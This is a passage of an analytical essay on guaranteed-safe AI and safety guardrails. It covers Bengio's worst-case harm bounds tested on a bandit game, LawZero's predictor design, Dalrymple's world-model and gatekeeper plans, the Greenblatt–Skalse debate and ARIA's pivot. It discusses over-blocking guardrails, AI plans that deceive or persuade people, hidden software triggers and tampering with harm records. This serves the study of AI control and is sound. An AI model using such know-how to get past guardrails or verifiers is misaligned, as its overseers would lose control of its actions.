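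If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold at an estimate of the best arm's expected average reward, which is about 4.1. A threshold of 4 makes the arithmetic easier.

Take an arm with five active features. On average, two or three of them pay. But one theory in the set says that all five do, in which case the average reward is 5 and the chance of exceeding 4 on a single pull is 84%. A guardrail that takes the worst case over all 1,024 theories rejects the arm at any threshold below that. The same calculation for other arms gives:

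| Active features | Highest harm probability under any theory | Average over all theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 16% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |

If the guardrail rejects any arm with an estimated harm probability above 10%, the worst-case rule allows only arms with at most two active features. The game assigns features at random, so in about 57% of episodes none of the ten arms qualifies and the episode ends before the first pull. A guardrail that averages over theories would allow arms with up to four active features, and at least one arm would qualify in 99% of episodes. But in 5 cases out of 16, a four-feature arm has a true harm probability of 16% or more, and the averaging guardrail would still allow it.

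Data can relax the worst-case rule, but only slowly. Suppose two theories remain, and they disagree about whether one particular feature yields reward. Each pull of an arm with that feature typically multiplies the odds in favour of the true theory by about 1.65. The odds have to reach about 20,000 to 1 to remove the wrong theory from the set, which takes around 20 such pulls, and an episode has at most 25 pulls in total.

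### What the guardrails did

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several rejection thresholds. One used the rule for independent data, although the data were not independent. Another used the plausible set, with various values of α. A third averaged harm over the posterior. The fourth used the true theory, to show what a guardrail could achieve with perfect knowledge.

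With α close to 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising the rejection threshold didn't help much, because the guardrail still overestimated the harm. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more reward this way, but at a threshold of 10%, early explosions became so common that reward began to fall. Intermediate values of α performed much like averaging, sometimes a little better or worse. The rule for independent data was about as conservative as a low α.

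The 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, and at values that small the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The middling values that let the agent play don't provide this guarantee. In this game, then, the designer faces roughly the choice that the argument concludes with, between a system without a guarantee and one that is nearly useless.

The theorem's bound is also looser than it needs to be. It puts a lower bound of 1 − 1,024α on how often the guardrail will avoid underestimating harm, which is negative when α is 0.001. Bengio and colleagues measured the actual frequency with an agent that chose arms at random and found that it was far above this bound for larger α. A tighter bound might therefore certify a larger α. But the high average frequency came from the less dangerous arms. When an arm's true probability of harm was 50%, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated it.

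The game is unusually favourable to a guaranteed-safe system because the true theory is on the list, the computer can update all 1,024 posteriors exactly, and there is no dispute about what counts as an explosion. The trade-off appears even here, so it doesn't depend on a bad world model. But we can infer little from the experiment about how severe the trade-off would be elsewhere. The agent starts with no data and a flat prior, whereas a power grid operator has decades of records that would rule out many theories before the first decision.

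### Theories that no data can remove

Bengio and colleagues list overcautiousness as their first open problem. Even with an arbitrarily large dataset, some simple theories that fit it might imply that harmless actions are harmful, and they ask whether there is a bound on how much this hampers the agent. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) have since proved, in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, that a pessimistic agent with access to mentors can learn to do about as well as the best mentor.

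The bandit has no troublesome theories of this kind. The data can't separate two theories that disagree only about a feature no arm has, but those theories also agree about how dangerous each arm is. Open-ended domains are different. In his blog post, Bengio suggests treating every computer program as a possible theory, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of length. If the shortest correct model of a power grid were 8,000 bits long (about a kilobyte, which is unrealistically short), a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.05 × 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰.

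A huge set is no great obstacle when data can tell the theories in it apart. A wrong program of the same length leaves the set once the data favour the truth by about 8,004 bits of evidence. If each observation supplies a tenth of a bit, that takes about 80,000 observations, which a grid operator could collect. The number of candidate programs doubles with every bit of length, but the evidence needed to eliminate any one of them grows only in proportion to the length.

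Some false theories fit the data as well as the true one. Consider a program that copies the true model but adds an exception under which the substation catches fire if anyone charges exactly 412 cars. If the exception takes 100 bits to write, the program's posterior stays at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the true theory's until someone charges 412 cars. That is tiny but still far larger than α, so the program stays in the set and the guardrail rejects charging 412 cars. Other programs make an exception for 411 cars, for any other number, or for tomorrow's date, so the guardrail also rejects a schedule that has worked for a thousand nights. Another program makes an exception for charging no cars at all, so the guardrail rejects every action, including the default, unless the specification counts only harm beyond what inaction would cause.

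So if the list of theories is rich enough, the α that guarantees coverage also admits, for each useful action, a theory under which that action is too dangerous, as premise 3 requires. In discussing errors in an estimated posterior, Bengio's post treats a missing theory as a serious danger, because the system may be confidently wrong about harm, but calls a spurious one "not too worrisome", since it only makes the system more cautious than it should be. That is a fair judgement about safety, but with one spurious exception per useful action, the extra caution blocks every useful action. The designer can't just delete the exceptions, because some of them might be true. For example, a program may behave well until an attacker triggers a hidden flaw.

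Keeping theories that fit the data equally well can also protect people. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when the system records it. The two theories make the same predictions until the recording process fails, so no earlier data can favour either. With a small enough α, both remain in the set. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt without data on any earlier attempt.

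### Averaging instead of taking the worst case

Later work from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, builds instead on Scientist AI, a proposal for an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out the proposal and argued that a system that ignores competing explanations of the data will be overconfident and therefore more likely to cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety argument for Scientist AI's central component, a predictor trained to approximate the posterior over statements about the world.

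In this design, the guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it abstains. It withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, if abstaining carries a 0.1% chance of harm and answering a 0.3% chance, the log-odds rise by about 1.1. An exception with a posterior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ barely changes either probability, so it can't block an answer. A disaster that is equally likely either way doesn't count against answering. The paper also requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. This rules out theories in which the laws change tomorrow, but apparently not a fixed law with an exception for something nobody has tried.

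The approach avoids the veto by guaranteeing less. The 2026 paper proves, under assumptions about training, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose guarded use would be dangerous according to the posterior. The theorems don't settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, and they don't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. In the committee analogy, the result concerns whether the chair reports the weighted vote faithfully, but the correct member can still lose that vote.

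Other recent papers examine the downsides of caution without listing theories. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies guardrails that stop AI agents before they make irreversible calls to software tools. One method, conformal calibration, uses past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Ray notes that this guarantee may come "via block-all". In the standard version of the method, a designer who wants to miss at most 1% of harmful calls needs at least 99 examples of harmful calls. With only 50, the only threshold that meets the guarantee blocks every call. Ray also shows that if blocking changes what the agent proposes next, scores collected without the guardrail may not reveal the real trade-off between missed harms and needless blocks.

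*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) relates how cautious a system must be to how good its overseer is. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus a penalty, which is the overseer's warning signal times a multiplier λ. Suppose a safe baseline action is always available and triggers no warning, no action beats it by more than 10 units of usefulness, and every harmful action triggers a warning of at least 0.5. Then λ = 20 is enough to keep every harmful action from beating the baseline. If one harmful action triggers a warning of only 0.01, λ has to be 1,000. A harmless action worth 10 units more than the baseline would then lose to the baseline if it triggered a false warning of 0.05. A single harmful action that the overseer almost misses can therefore make the system give up many useful ones.

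### When the truth is not on the list

All the bounds in the 2024 paper require the true theory to have a prior above zero. To show what can happen otherwise, Bengio and colleagues describe a learner that observes a fair coin but considers only two theories, one in which heads has some probability p above one half and one in which tails does. The posterior swings between the two theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

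The swings can be large even in a short run. If p is 70%, a surplus of ten heads gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the heads theory. A fair coin tossed 100 times has a 37% chance of producing a surplus at least that large, of either heads or tails. A plausible set with α = 0.001 would then contain only one theory, which would be wrong. A set can therefore be narrow because the learner considered too few theories, even when the data seem to have settled the matter.

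Bengio and colleagues point out that, for independent data, the theories closest to the truth can replace it in the convergence result. Closeness here means how well a theory predicts the data as a whole, so a model that predicts a grid's load almost perfectly on ordinary days could still be badly wrong about the rare surge that overloads a transformer. The 2026 paper also assumes that at least one correct causal model is available, and justifies this by allowing models of any length written in natural language, mathematics and code. That makes it more plausible that the truth is in the set, but such models can also express every exception about the 412 cars.

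Robotics researchers have tried updating the set as the robot works. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) continuously estimates how uncertain a learned world model is, then predicts the worst case under the current estimate. This allows the set to be small when the model is working well, whereas a set fixed in advance must always be large enough for the worst expected conditions. But whether the updated set contains the truth depends on how good the current estimate is, and a robot may have little evidence of an error it has not yet encountered.

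### Errors over many steps

The great advantage of the bound based on the plausible set is that the 5% chance of losing the true theory covers the whole run, whether it lasts 25 steps or 10,000, because the theory doesn't change. The compounding formula from Dalrymple and colleagues describes a world model that can make a new error at every step. At the error rate used earlier, one in a thousand per step, the guarantee is still 0.90 after 100 steps but only 0.00005 after 10,000. Keeping it at 0.95 for 10,000 steps would require an error rate of about 1 in 200,000 per step.

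Which calculation applies depends on the source of the errors. If the system is uncertain about a fixed fact, such as which features are rewarded, the first calculation is right, and a long run needs no extra coverage. If the world keeps changing in ways that no theory on the list describes, as when households buy new kinds of appliances, the second is more accurate.

Even if the set always contains the truth, the risks of permitted actions accumulate. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent that takes a 10% risk of an explosion at each of 25 steps has about a 93% chance of causing at least one. To keep the total risk below 5%, it would have to limit the risk at each step to about 0.2%. With an explosion threshold of 4, the worst-case guardrail would then initially allow only arms with at most one active feature, and about 90% of episodes would have no such arm. For 10,000 steps, the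 limit would be about 1 in 200,000 per step, and even a one-feature arm would be rejected. This is one reason to certify a system for short periods.

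## Limiting what the world model has to cover

If a list of theories is rich enough, every useful action does harm under at least one of them. Designers can avoid this by limiting what the world model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues take this approach in response to premise 2, which holds that a set covering the truth in an open-ended domain must be very large. They would leave out whatever is irrelevant to the specification, describe people only by what they might do, deploy a system in one domain for a limited time, and write specifications that the system can satisfy completely. Each step makes the truth easier to cover but has some drawback.

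### Leaving out irrelevant detail

A world model doesn't have to predict everything, and Dalrymple and colleagues add that its predictions needn't always be precise. The right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the system.

In the substation example, a model that records which of 1,000 households have their oven on has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. If the transformer's temperature depends only on how many ovens are on, a model with 1,001 states predicts the same temperatures. But if the specification also covers the cable under each street, the total isn't enough, because 200 ovens on one street may melt a cable that 200 ovens spread across the district would not. The designer must either model the streets separately, which takes more computation, or assume that every oven in use is on the worst street, which wastes capacity.

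Leaving out irrelevant variables helps the engineers, because people can audit a model with 1,001 states and need less evidence to claim that it covers the truth. Models that differ only in irrelevant variables never ruled out any action, so removing them doesn't enlarge the admissible set.

An exception such as "the substation catches fire if anyone charges exactly 412 cars" is about harm itself, so this kind of simplification doesn't remove it. To rule it out, the designers have to commit to a physical theory of transformers in which the number 412 plays no special role. That is easy to defend for a transformer, but a similar assumption is much harder to defend for software, where a hidden trigger like this is a real possibility.

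### People as sets of possible behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues propose representing people by sets of possible behaviours. This is a form of nondeterminism, the computer science term for when a machine may take any of several steps. A behaviour in the set can itself involve chance, such as "plugs in the car on 80% of evenings". The set stays readable because it doesn't have to explain why people do what they do.

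Allowing for every combination can require far more reserve capacity than drivers have ever needed. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers has a button that overrides the scheduler and charges the car immediately at 7 kilowatts. The set includes an evening when everyone presses the button at once, so the substation needs 7 megawatts in reserve. If no more than 300 drivers have ever done this together, 2.1 megawatts would have covered every evening so far. The designers could add a rule that at most 400 drivers press the button at the same time. Someone has to justify that rule if it is a forecast of what drivers will do, but if the chargers enforce it, the designers only have to trust the chargers.

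Nondeterminism works badly when all the harm depends on people's choices. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may take it as directed or take the whole bottle. If the set of behaviours includes everything a person could do with an answer, almost any informative answer is dangerous under at least one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust specification against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. The designer has to either narrow the set, as engineers of self-driving cars do when they assume that other drivers follow certain rules, or choose tasks that are safe whatever people do.

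### One domain, for a limited time

A specification can keep a system inside the domain that its model covers. For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues would also require that nothing move the system into conditions where the theories are not known to be accurate. The model then has to describe only the conditions where the theories are known to be accurate, and the boundary of those conditions.

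David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, relied on the same idea in an earlier and more ambitious plan, the Open Agency Architecture. Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that the plan doesn't need a finished theory of physics. If an AI might interfere with experiments at CERN, the verifier stops it from doing so. The designer accepts inaction outside the boundary in return for useful action inside it. This trade-off suits a power scheduler, which doesn't need to act at CERN, but it is a poor fit for an AI that is supposed to do new physics.

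Limiting how long a certificate lasts helps because forecasts get less accurate further ahead. In the substation example, if the uncertainty about background heat, ρ, grows by 0.05 for every hour of the forecast and r stays at 0.5, a 24-hour certificate is impossible because ρ reaches 1.2 and no schedule is admissible. A 12-hour certificate allows 266 cars, a 4-hour certificate 533, and a 1-hour certificate 633. When a certificate runs out, the verifier checks the system again with fresh data. If the check fails, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. Dalrymple's original ARIA thesis called for a backup policy for such cases that would perform worse but have stronger guarantees across more situations.

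A schedule certified as safe for an hour might leave the transformer so hot that no schedule is safe for the next hour, even one that charges no cars. Each short certificate therefore also has to show that the system can still reach a safe state when the certificate expires. Renewing the certificate every hour doesn't prevent errors from compounding over a year unless each renewal brings new evidence about whether the model is right.

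A more serious difficulty is delayed harm. A program certified for a day could open a backdoor that an attacker uses next month, and it would still pass if the verifier looked only one day ahead. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues rules this out by requiring the world model to include every future effect that bears on the specification. A short deployment therefore shortens the forecast only if the system's effects also fade quickly. Heat in an electrical transformer fades quickly, but software, new molecules and published information can go on having effects for years.

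### Specifications with an end

Dalrymple and colleagues also require safety specifications to be bounded, meaning that a system can, in theory, satisfy them completely. "Keep the transformer below its limit" is bounded, because once a schedule does this, the optimiser has no reason to look for a better one. "Deliver as much power as possible" may be unbounded. A powerful optimiser with an unbounded goal will keep searching for improvements, and the search is likely to end in unusual states of the world where nobody has tested the model.

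This requirement means only that full satisfaction must be conceivable, whereas a robust constraint needs one action that satisfies the specification under every model in the set. For example, the limit on the transformer's temperature is bounded, but at ρ = 1.2 no schedule is guaranteed to respect it.

A bounded specification can require a minimum amount of useful work, such as charging at least 300 cars, which stops the verifier from certifying a schedule that charges only ten. With the 12-hour certificate, however, the temperature limit allows at most 266 cars, so no schedule passes.

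### Zero-days and a million models

The most detailed argument about premise 2 took place in the comments on the forum post where Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues presented their paper. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Dalrymple's world model was very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour to help build it. He gave the example of the AI that could never run any code because its world model couldn't distinguish zero-days from safe programs. A model that could distinguish them would probably need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI that wrote the code. Greenblatt also doubted that anyone could prove much about a model that needs too much compute to run on many inputs.

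Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied that people don't have to build the world model by hand, and that it doesn't have to predict as well as the AI. It only has to predict the variables that matter to the specification well, for the outputs the AI may produce. Greenblatt thought this restriction saved no effort, since almost anything in the world can influence those variables. He compared it to asking for a language model that only has to predict scientific papers in lower case, which he thought would be as hard to build as one that predicts all text.

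The two also disagreed about Bengio's proposal to keep many hypotheses at once. Skalse supported it because neural networks often learn one pattern in their training data and ignore others that fit equally well. For instance, a network trained to distinguish types of tank may instead learn to distinguish night from day. Greenblatt asked whether fixing this would take a handful of hypotheses or a million, adding, "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?"

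Skalse answered that we can be nearly certain of a partial hypothesis even when every complete model is improbable. If we pick a building at random from anywhere on Earth, any particular floor plan may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. Similarly, nobody can predict the stock market's path, but we can be confident that it grows on average. He thought such partial hypotheses were enough in many cases, and perhaps in all.

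Skalse also pointed out that engineers already verify some things without a full model of their surroundings. They can prove that a cryptographic protocol is unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. They can also prove that a program will finish within a fixed time and memory without predicting its inputs, and that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. Skalse suggested that specifications such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might need similarly modest models, though he accepted that more ambitious specifications might need more extensive ones.

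Greenblatt agreed that people can check outputs in cases like these. But conventional tools already do this, so he asked for an interesting case where those tools fail and a purpose-built world model would succeed. He didn't think a perfectly readable model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be useful. Skalse replied that GPT-3's abilities were broad but shallow, and that verification mostly needs deep abilities in a narrow area. His example was a detailed model of the human body, which people might use to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, and so to certify an AI that designs drugs. No such model exists, but he thought AI tools could plausibly produce one fairly soon.

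### Which tasks the examples fit

The floor plan example doesn't resolve Greenblatt's question about being conservative. Suppose there are a million equally likely plans and 50 of them have no door. Averaging over the plans gives a 99.995% chance of a door, but a worst-case rule gives 0 because some plans have no door. Skalse's near-certainty comes from averaging, so it helps a guardrail that averages, such as the one in the LawZero design. It helps a robust constraint only if the partial hypothesis holds in every model in the set, or if someone is willing to discard the models where it doesn't. The stock market example has the further problem that stocks can grow on average and still lose half the money next year, and a safety specification would usually be about that loss.

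Cryptography is a much better reply. A proof about a protocol may cover every message that an attacker with limited computing power could send. That set of behaviours is enormous, but the protocol is still useful because its designers built it so that none of them matters. Premise 2 is therefore true here, but premise 3 is false. By contrast, the proof about the bridge covers only earthquakes up to a certain size, so the case for the bridge's safety also depends on a separate estimate of how often larger ones occur.

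Greenblatt's example fits an AI that may submit any program, but "never be able to run any code" is too strong. A verifier only has to recognise enough safe programs to be useful, without classifying every program as safe or unsafe. It can require the AI to supply each program with a proof that, say, the program never writes outside its own memory. It then rejects programs without proofs, including many harmless ones. The proof may still cover the wrong properties. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the underlying hardware.

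Skalse's drug example is one of the hard cases. A new molecule has no accompanying proof that it is harmless, and its designer can't change the human body to make a proof easier to find. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that have to be learned from observation. Until a world model covers the relevant biology almost completely, a cautious verifier will reject every new molecule.

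Skalse's side is strongest for artefacts that engineers can design to be checkable, and for narrow prohibitions such as restricting an AI to one communication channel. Greenblatt's side has its best case when safe and dangerous outputs look alike until they are used in a complicated world. An AI restricted to one channel may also still be able to do plenty of harm through it, if people act on whatever the AI tells them.

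### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture depended on a conjecture about specifications that he named the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with what is permitted or forbidden). It holds that a list of prohibitions people can understand is enough to avoid catastrophe, without a theory of everything they value. Kolly and Segerie report his analogy that you can be confident your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music.

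In Dalrymple's formulation, each condition is a feature of how events unfold, with a score that is 0 at best and negative otherwise. A feature for noise might be 0 below 80 decibels and fall as the sound gets louder. The hypothesis then makes two claims about some list of these features:

1. If all the features are near 0, humanity very probably survives.
2. It is feasible, with high probability and with technology within the reach of science, to bring all the features to 0.

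Dalrymple hoped to build the list from boundaries, such as those around a person's body. The mathematical tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and the outside of something must pass. An AI that respects these boundaries can't shoot anyone or release a virus. But it probably can't be required to prevent deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and preventing it would mean crossing that boundary. The world model has less to cover, since it can represent what reaches a person without predicting everything that happens inside.

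The second claim assumes that collapse doesn't occur. In a plan that requires safety under every model in an uncertainty set U, "feasible" has to mean that there is a policy a for which

P_m(all features near 0 | a) ≥ 1 − δ for every model m in U.

If harm means that some feature is not near 0, this is the robust constraint, and the hypothesis is that some policy satisfies it. That policy can't be inaction, because the plan was meant to end a period in which other people's AI systems might cause a catastrophe, and doing nothing leaves that danger in place. (Dalrymple would count only the AI's own effects for an initial period, so inaction would pass at first but not later.) The hypothesis is therefore a claim that the admissible set contains a powerful and useful policy. Anyone who doubts this will doubt the hypothesis for the same reason, so it can't be used to persuade them.

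The plan also relied on a scientific sufficiency hypothesis, which Kolly and Segerie say requires a set of world models large enough that reality is not too distant from it. Enlarging the set makes this hypothesis more likely to be true but the feasibility claim less likely, and Dalrymple needs one set for which both hold. Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation that used infra-Bayesianism, the framework Dalrymple had chosen for worst-case reasoning over sets of probability distributions. They proposed starting with a toy version of the video game Super Mario and then applying the method to smart grids.

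Dalrymple expected that if his hypotheses were false, this would be discovered before deployment, and the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is right for the feasibility hypothesis, since the search for a certified policy would find none. It is doubtful for the hypothesis that keeping all the features near 0 prevents terrible harm. If that is false, the verifier will still approve a policy that keeps them near 0, even if people are badly harmed. The plan includes using language models to look for situations in which the conditions hold and people are still unhappy, but this search can miss some.

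Dalrymple was optimistic about conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution, but Kolly and Segerie warned that a system with great influence over the world might have to rely on those conditions for decades. They found it unclear how much of the biosphere and of human civilisation the model would have to simulate. Dalrymple thought the modelling project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, but a later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found that estimate very implausible.

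The same reviewer asked for examples of what the approach would allow, and suggested that running a robot factory was roughly the minimum a useful AI should be able to do. The reviewer didn't believe that anyone could build such a factory and prove it safe by this method. This is a strong objection because a robot, like a program, can continue to act in places that the factory's model doesn't describe. We can infer little about what the robots will do later from the factory's respect for boundaries during manufacture, and modelling their later behaviour brings back the open-ended world that the hypothesis was meant to avoid. The reviewer expected small prototypes to fail, and thought this was a good reason to build them early.

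### Does a dangerous AI prove that a good model exists?

Dalrymple and colleagues' bolder argument is that a world predictable enough for dangerous AI plans is predictable enough to model. This is sound, but it shows only that some model is possible, and people may be unable to inspect that model. The AI's knowledge may exist only in the weights of a neural network that nobody can read. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models, which runs from 0 to 5, a trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. A successful plan is evidence that something like level 1 is possible. Their own doubts about modelling human behaviour apply here too, since many of the feared plans involve deceiving or persuading people.

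Predicting that an attack will work is also easier than predicting that a plan is safe. An AI planning to black out a district might need to know only that tripping a particular substation overloads its neighbours, whereas a verifier certifying a schedule has to bound every way the schedule could cause a blackout. Certifying safety also requires more accuracy, because a plan for a catastrophe is alarming if it works 70% of the time, while a specification might allow a harm probability of only one in ten thousand.

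Reliable action does not always depend on good forecasts. A driver can get through a busy street by watching and reacting, without knowing where each pedestrian will be in five minutes. An AI could carry out a long plan the same way, adjusting when something unexpected happens. A certified system can also react to events, but its verifier has to show in advance that the reactions will be good enough.

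Dalrymple and colleagues observe, however, that the rules of chess are simpler than any policy that plays chess well, so a readable model of the world may exist even when the AI's policy is unreadable. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain. Power networks resemble chess because engineers know the equations and the difficulty is mostly the number of parts, but nobody has written down the rules for how a population responds to persuasion.

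### What became of the ARIA programme

Dalrymple's ARIA programme, whose budget is now £59 million, was the best-funded attempt to find out how useful a certified system could be. The goal in his original thesis was a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. By the end of the programme, he wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where AI tools or controllers beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. Full deployment in that domain would have to be worth billions of pounds.

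He also argued that countries and companies might agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if this approach made advanced AI safe in under 15 years and, in the meantime, delivered more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could. By that standard, a method that gave up nine-tenths of the value would still succeed, but one that certified only inaction would fail.

In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped the machine-learning part of the programme because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical equipment. ARIA's programme page gives as a further reason that the rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI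 might not become openly available. The 2026 thesis by Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She redirected the programme towards making society more resilient.

| | Original thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A gatekeeper that certifies what an AI does in the world | Open-source tools with which AI agents produce verified software, models and controllers |
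| First applications | Physical and operational systems, such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
| Wider aim | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Resilience against attacks and accidents |

The revision is not evidence that the critics were right, because none of the stated reasons for it is that uncertainty sets turned out too large or that certified controllers did too little. But it postpones the work that would have tested the critics' claims and starts with software, where premise 2 is weakest. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the machine it runs on, so a proof can cover every input without a model of society.

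Software also makes it easier to forbid useless solutions. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first proof point was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. A firewall that drops every message would let no attack through, but the designers can rule it out by also requiring that authorised messages be delivered. A proof can cover both requirements. For code translation, Dalrymple and colleagues propose requiring the new program to do the same as the old one, which rules out an empty program, and to contain no vulnerabilities of certain kinds.

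Ammann's later applications still include physical systems, some with monitors and backup controllers. For scientific models of subjects such as epidemics and the economy, where causes are uncertain, she suggests that verifiers may have to check "consistency" instead of "correctness". This is a sensible aim for a tool that helps scientists, but it means no longer claiming that the model covers the truth.

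The best example of useful certified behaviour that Ammann cites is HACMS, an earlier project funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of these components was seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verified software can evidently do real work in a hostile environment, but the proofs concerned the software and did not bound all the harm that a flight might cause.

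Neither Ammann's thesis nor ARIA's programme page reports a certified AI controller operating in a physical system. The team on the page's featured project, on medicine supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and identified promising uses, and was working with companies to build and test tools. The original thesis had called for a learned controller with a proven safety bound that outperformed uncertified controllers, at least in simulation. A controller that did this under a set of models wide enough for grid engineers to believe in would be direct evidence against premise 3.

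## Changing the shape of the set and the timing of decisions

Premise 3 can fail even when the uncertainty set has to be wide. What a system can safely do depends on which bad outcomes can happen together as well as how bad each one can be, and the system can sometimes leave some decisions until after it starts. For example, a scheduler may be unable to charge any cars under one uncertainty set but able to charge over a hundred under another, even though both sets give every home in the district the same range of possible electricity use.

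### The box and the budget

The simplest uncertainty set gives each unknown parameter a range and includes every combination of values. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization Using Scenario-Induced Uncertainty Sets* (Cheramin, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) traces this "box" to Soyster in 1973. A plan that is safe for the whole box must be safe in the corner where every parameter takes its worst value at once.

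Suppose a substation can carry 840 kilowatts and supplies three streets. The forecast is 200 kilowatts for each street, but the true loads could differ from the forecast by up to 100, 80 and 60 kilowatts respectively. In the worst corner of the box, the streets use 600 + 240 = 840 kilowatts. That leaves no capacity for charging cars, so the only admissible schedule charges none.

Bertsimas and Sim proposed a less demanding set in 2004. The designer picks a number Γ, called the budget of uncertainty, and assumes that at most Γ of the parameters differ from their forecasts. The robust constraint becomes

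Σ aⱼxⱼ + (largest sum of âⱼ|xⱼ| over any Γ parameters) ≤ b

Here aⱼ is the forecast for parameter j, âⱼ is the largest possible deviation from that forecast, xⱼ is the decision parameter j multiplies, and b is the limit. In the example, every xⱼ is 1 because the operator has to supply all three streets, and b is the capacity left after charging.

| Γ | Allowance for deviations (kW) | Left for charging (kW) | Cars at 7 kW each |
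|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 240 | 34 |
| 1 | 100 | 140 | 20 |
| 2 | 180 | 60 | 8 |
| 3 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

With Γ = 3, the budget gives the same result as the box. With Γ = 2, each street can still reach its own maximum, but all three can't do so on the same evening.

Bertsimas and colleagues report a theorem in their survey that can justify lowering Γ. If n parameters vary independently and symmetrically around their forecasts, a plan that satisfies the constraint for Γ will break the true limit with probability at most exp(−Γ²/2n). For three streets and Γ = 2, this bound is 51%, which is almost useless, but the true probability can be much lower. If each load is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the eight-car schedule overloads the substation about 0.8% of the time.

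The theorem is much more useful when there are many parameters. To keep the bound below 1 in 10,000, the designer needs a Γ of 43 for 100 parameters, 136 for 1,000, and 430 for 10,000. With 18 parameters or fewer, the required Γ is larger than the number of parameters, so the designer might as well use the box.

Suppose a district has 1,000 homes and a substation that can carry 2,000 kilowatts. Each home is expected to use 1 kilowatt but might use anything from 0 to 2. The box allows for every home using 2 at once, which leaves nothing for cars. A budget of 136 allows for household use of up to 1,136 kilowatts, so the scheduler can charge 123 cars.

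On a typical evening, nearly every home uses a little more or less than its forecast, so the actual loads are not in the budget set. The schedule is still safe because most of the deviations cancel out. Premise 1, that the set has to contain the truth, still applies, but the relevant set is the set of probability distributions under which the loads are independent, symmetric and within their ranges. If the true distribution isn't one of these, the theorem doesn't bound the risk.

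### One cold evening

The independence assumption fails when many parameters have a common cause. If a cold snap adds 0.2 kilowatts to every home's load, each load can easily stay within its range, but the total rises by 200 kilowatts and the budget allowed for only 136. The scheduler has given the remaining capacity to cars, so the substation overloads on almost every such evening. If one evening in 20 is this cold, the probability of an overload is about 5%, or 500 times the designer's intended limit.

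The designer can fix this by treating the cold as a separate parameter and always assuming its worst value. The allowance is then 200 + 136 = 336 kilowatts, and the scheduler can charge 94 cars instead of 123. This reduction is modest, but the designer has to think of the cold in advance. The designer also has to do the same for a televised football final, a change of tariff at midnight, or a software update that makes every charger start at once.

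A weaker theorem in the same survey doesn't assume independence and requires only the means and covariances of the parameters. Suppose the loads are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of half a kilowatt. To keep the probability of an overload below 1 in 10,000, this theorem requires an allowance of about 1,580 kilowatts, compared with 1,000 for the box. So the budget's 123 cars depend mostly on the assumption that the homes are independent.

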